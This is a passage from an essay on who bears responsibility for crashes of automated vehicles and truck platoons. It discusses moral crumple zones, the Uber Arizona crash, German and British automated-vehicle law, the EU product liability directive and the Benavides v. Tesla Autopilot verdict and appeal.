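The theory could also give companies an excuse to remove people. If control does not require a driver, a haulier can empty the cabs and say that its trucks still respond to human values. The tracing test is the main defence against this because it requires a real person who knows enough and is motivated to prevent harm. Calvert and colleagues likewise reject nominal liability for someone who had no real control. But a company could easily satisfy the test's wording by appointing a well-informed manager with little power. The theory is therefore more useful for finding faults in a design than for certifying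 that it has none.

### Blame for the person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator when control is spread widely. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts stressed human error although the automation had left the operators confused.

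In a more recent example, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, but the software had also failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver did neglect the job, but Elish's point is that the other causes received much less of the blame.

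A lead driver with four driverless trucks behind is in a worse position, because even perfect attention would not prevent many of the crashes. Suppose each truck has a serious crash once every 10 million km, and the driver leads convoys for 100,000 km a year over 30 years. On average, the driver's own truck would have 0.3 crashes in that time, and the whole convoy would have 1.5. A driver responsible for all five trucks would have to answer for all of those crashes, four fifths of which would start with a truck the driver was not in.

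ENSEMBLE avoided this by making the lead driver responsible for the safety of the first truck only. Calvert and colleagues describe a leader who can be responsible for the whole platoon while the system is on. It would be fairer to base the leader's responsibility on what the leader can do. The leader should answer for decisions such as the speed, the lane and whether to keep going in snow. If the fourth truck fails to brake for a car that cuts in, whoever built, maintained or approved that truck is to blame.

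A haulier's contract or police habits could still shift the blame to the driver of the lead truck. Legislators can prevent this by deciding in advance who is responsible for a truck that drives itself. Tom Simpson, in a project description for the Blavatnik School of Government, argues that regulation can close the responsibility gap in this way, by creating new responsibilities.

### German and British law

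In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, must compensate people it injures even if nobody was at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. A 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed drivers of level 3 vehicles to turn their attention away from the road. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when circumstances make it obvious that they need to.

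A further amendment in 2021 allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each must have a technical supervisor who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. When an automated system causes an accident, the limit on what the keeper must pay for deaths and injuries regardless of fault doubles from €5 million to €10 million. Victims who can prove fault may claim more.

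For a convoy, this means the keeper of each truck pays for the harm that truck causes, and hauliers can divide the cost according to how much each truck contributed. It also creates the role of technical supervisor, which fits the tracing test well. But a haulier that gave this role to the lead driver would recreate the moral crumple zone, since nobody can safely drive one truck and supervise four others.

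A 2024 EU directive will also make manufacturers' liability stricter. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to show that defective driving software caused the harm, but not that the software's maker was careless.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in moving responsibility away from the driver. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but must take over when properly prompted and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody is in the driving seat, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then reclaim the money from whoever caused the crash.

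In 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, so the main protections are not yet in force. They would not cover a supported platoon, because its drivers have to watch the road. Driverless followers are a harder case, because the Act counts a vehicle as driving itself only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If a haulier told the lead driver to watch the trucks behind and be ready to stop them, those trucks might not qualify. Both the haulier and the lead driver would be better off if the haulier bought followers that need no watching.

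The new UN regulation for automated driving also gives the manufacturer much of the responsibility, but it governs vehicle approval, and each country still decides who pays after a crash.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts usually divide responsibility after the event by asking who was at fault and whether the product was defective. The best-known recent case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

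Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be watching. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Even so, in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award against the company as $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

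The split fits the tracing test. McGee knew he was the driver but testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla knew the system's limits and relied on drivers to make up for them. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports Tesla and warns against making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the verdict reversed, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the verdict stands, they want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times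 the compensation, which would be about $128 million counting only Tesla's share of the compensation.

The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that claims about Autopilot's safety misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and denied any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal is still pending.

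Juries do not always divide the blame. In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. If Tesla wins the appeal in *Benavides*, companies selling supervised systems will have more reason to keep a driver aboard to take the blame, but if the verdict stands, telling drivers that they are responsible will be a weaker defence.

A maker of short-gap platoons would find that defence harder to use than Tesla did, because a driver 0.8 seconds behind a trailer could hit it even while watching the road. McGee could probably have stopped if he had been watching.
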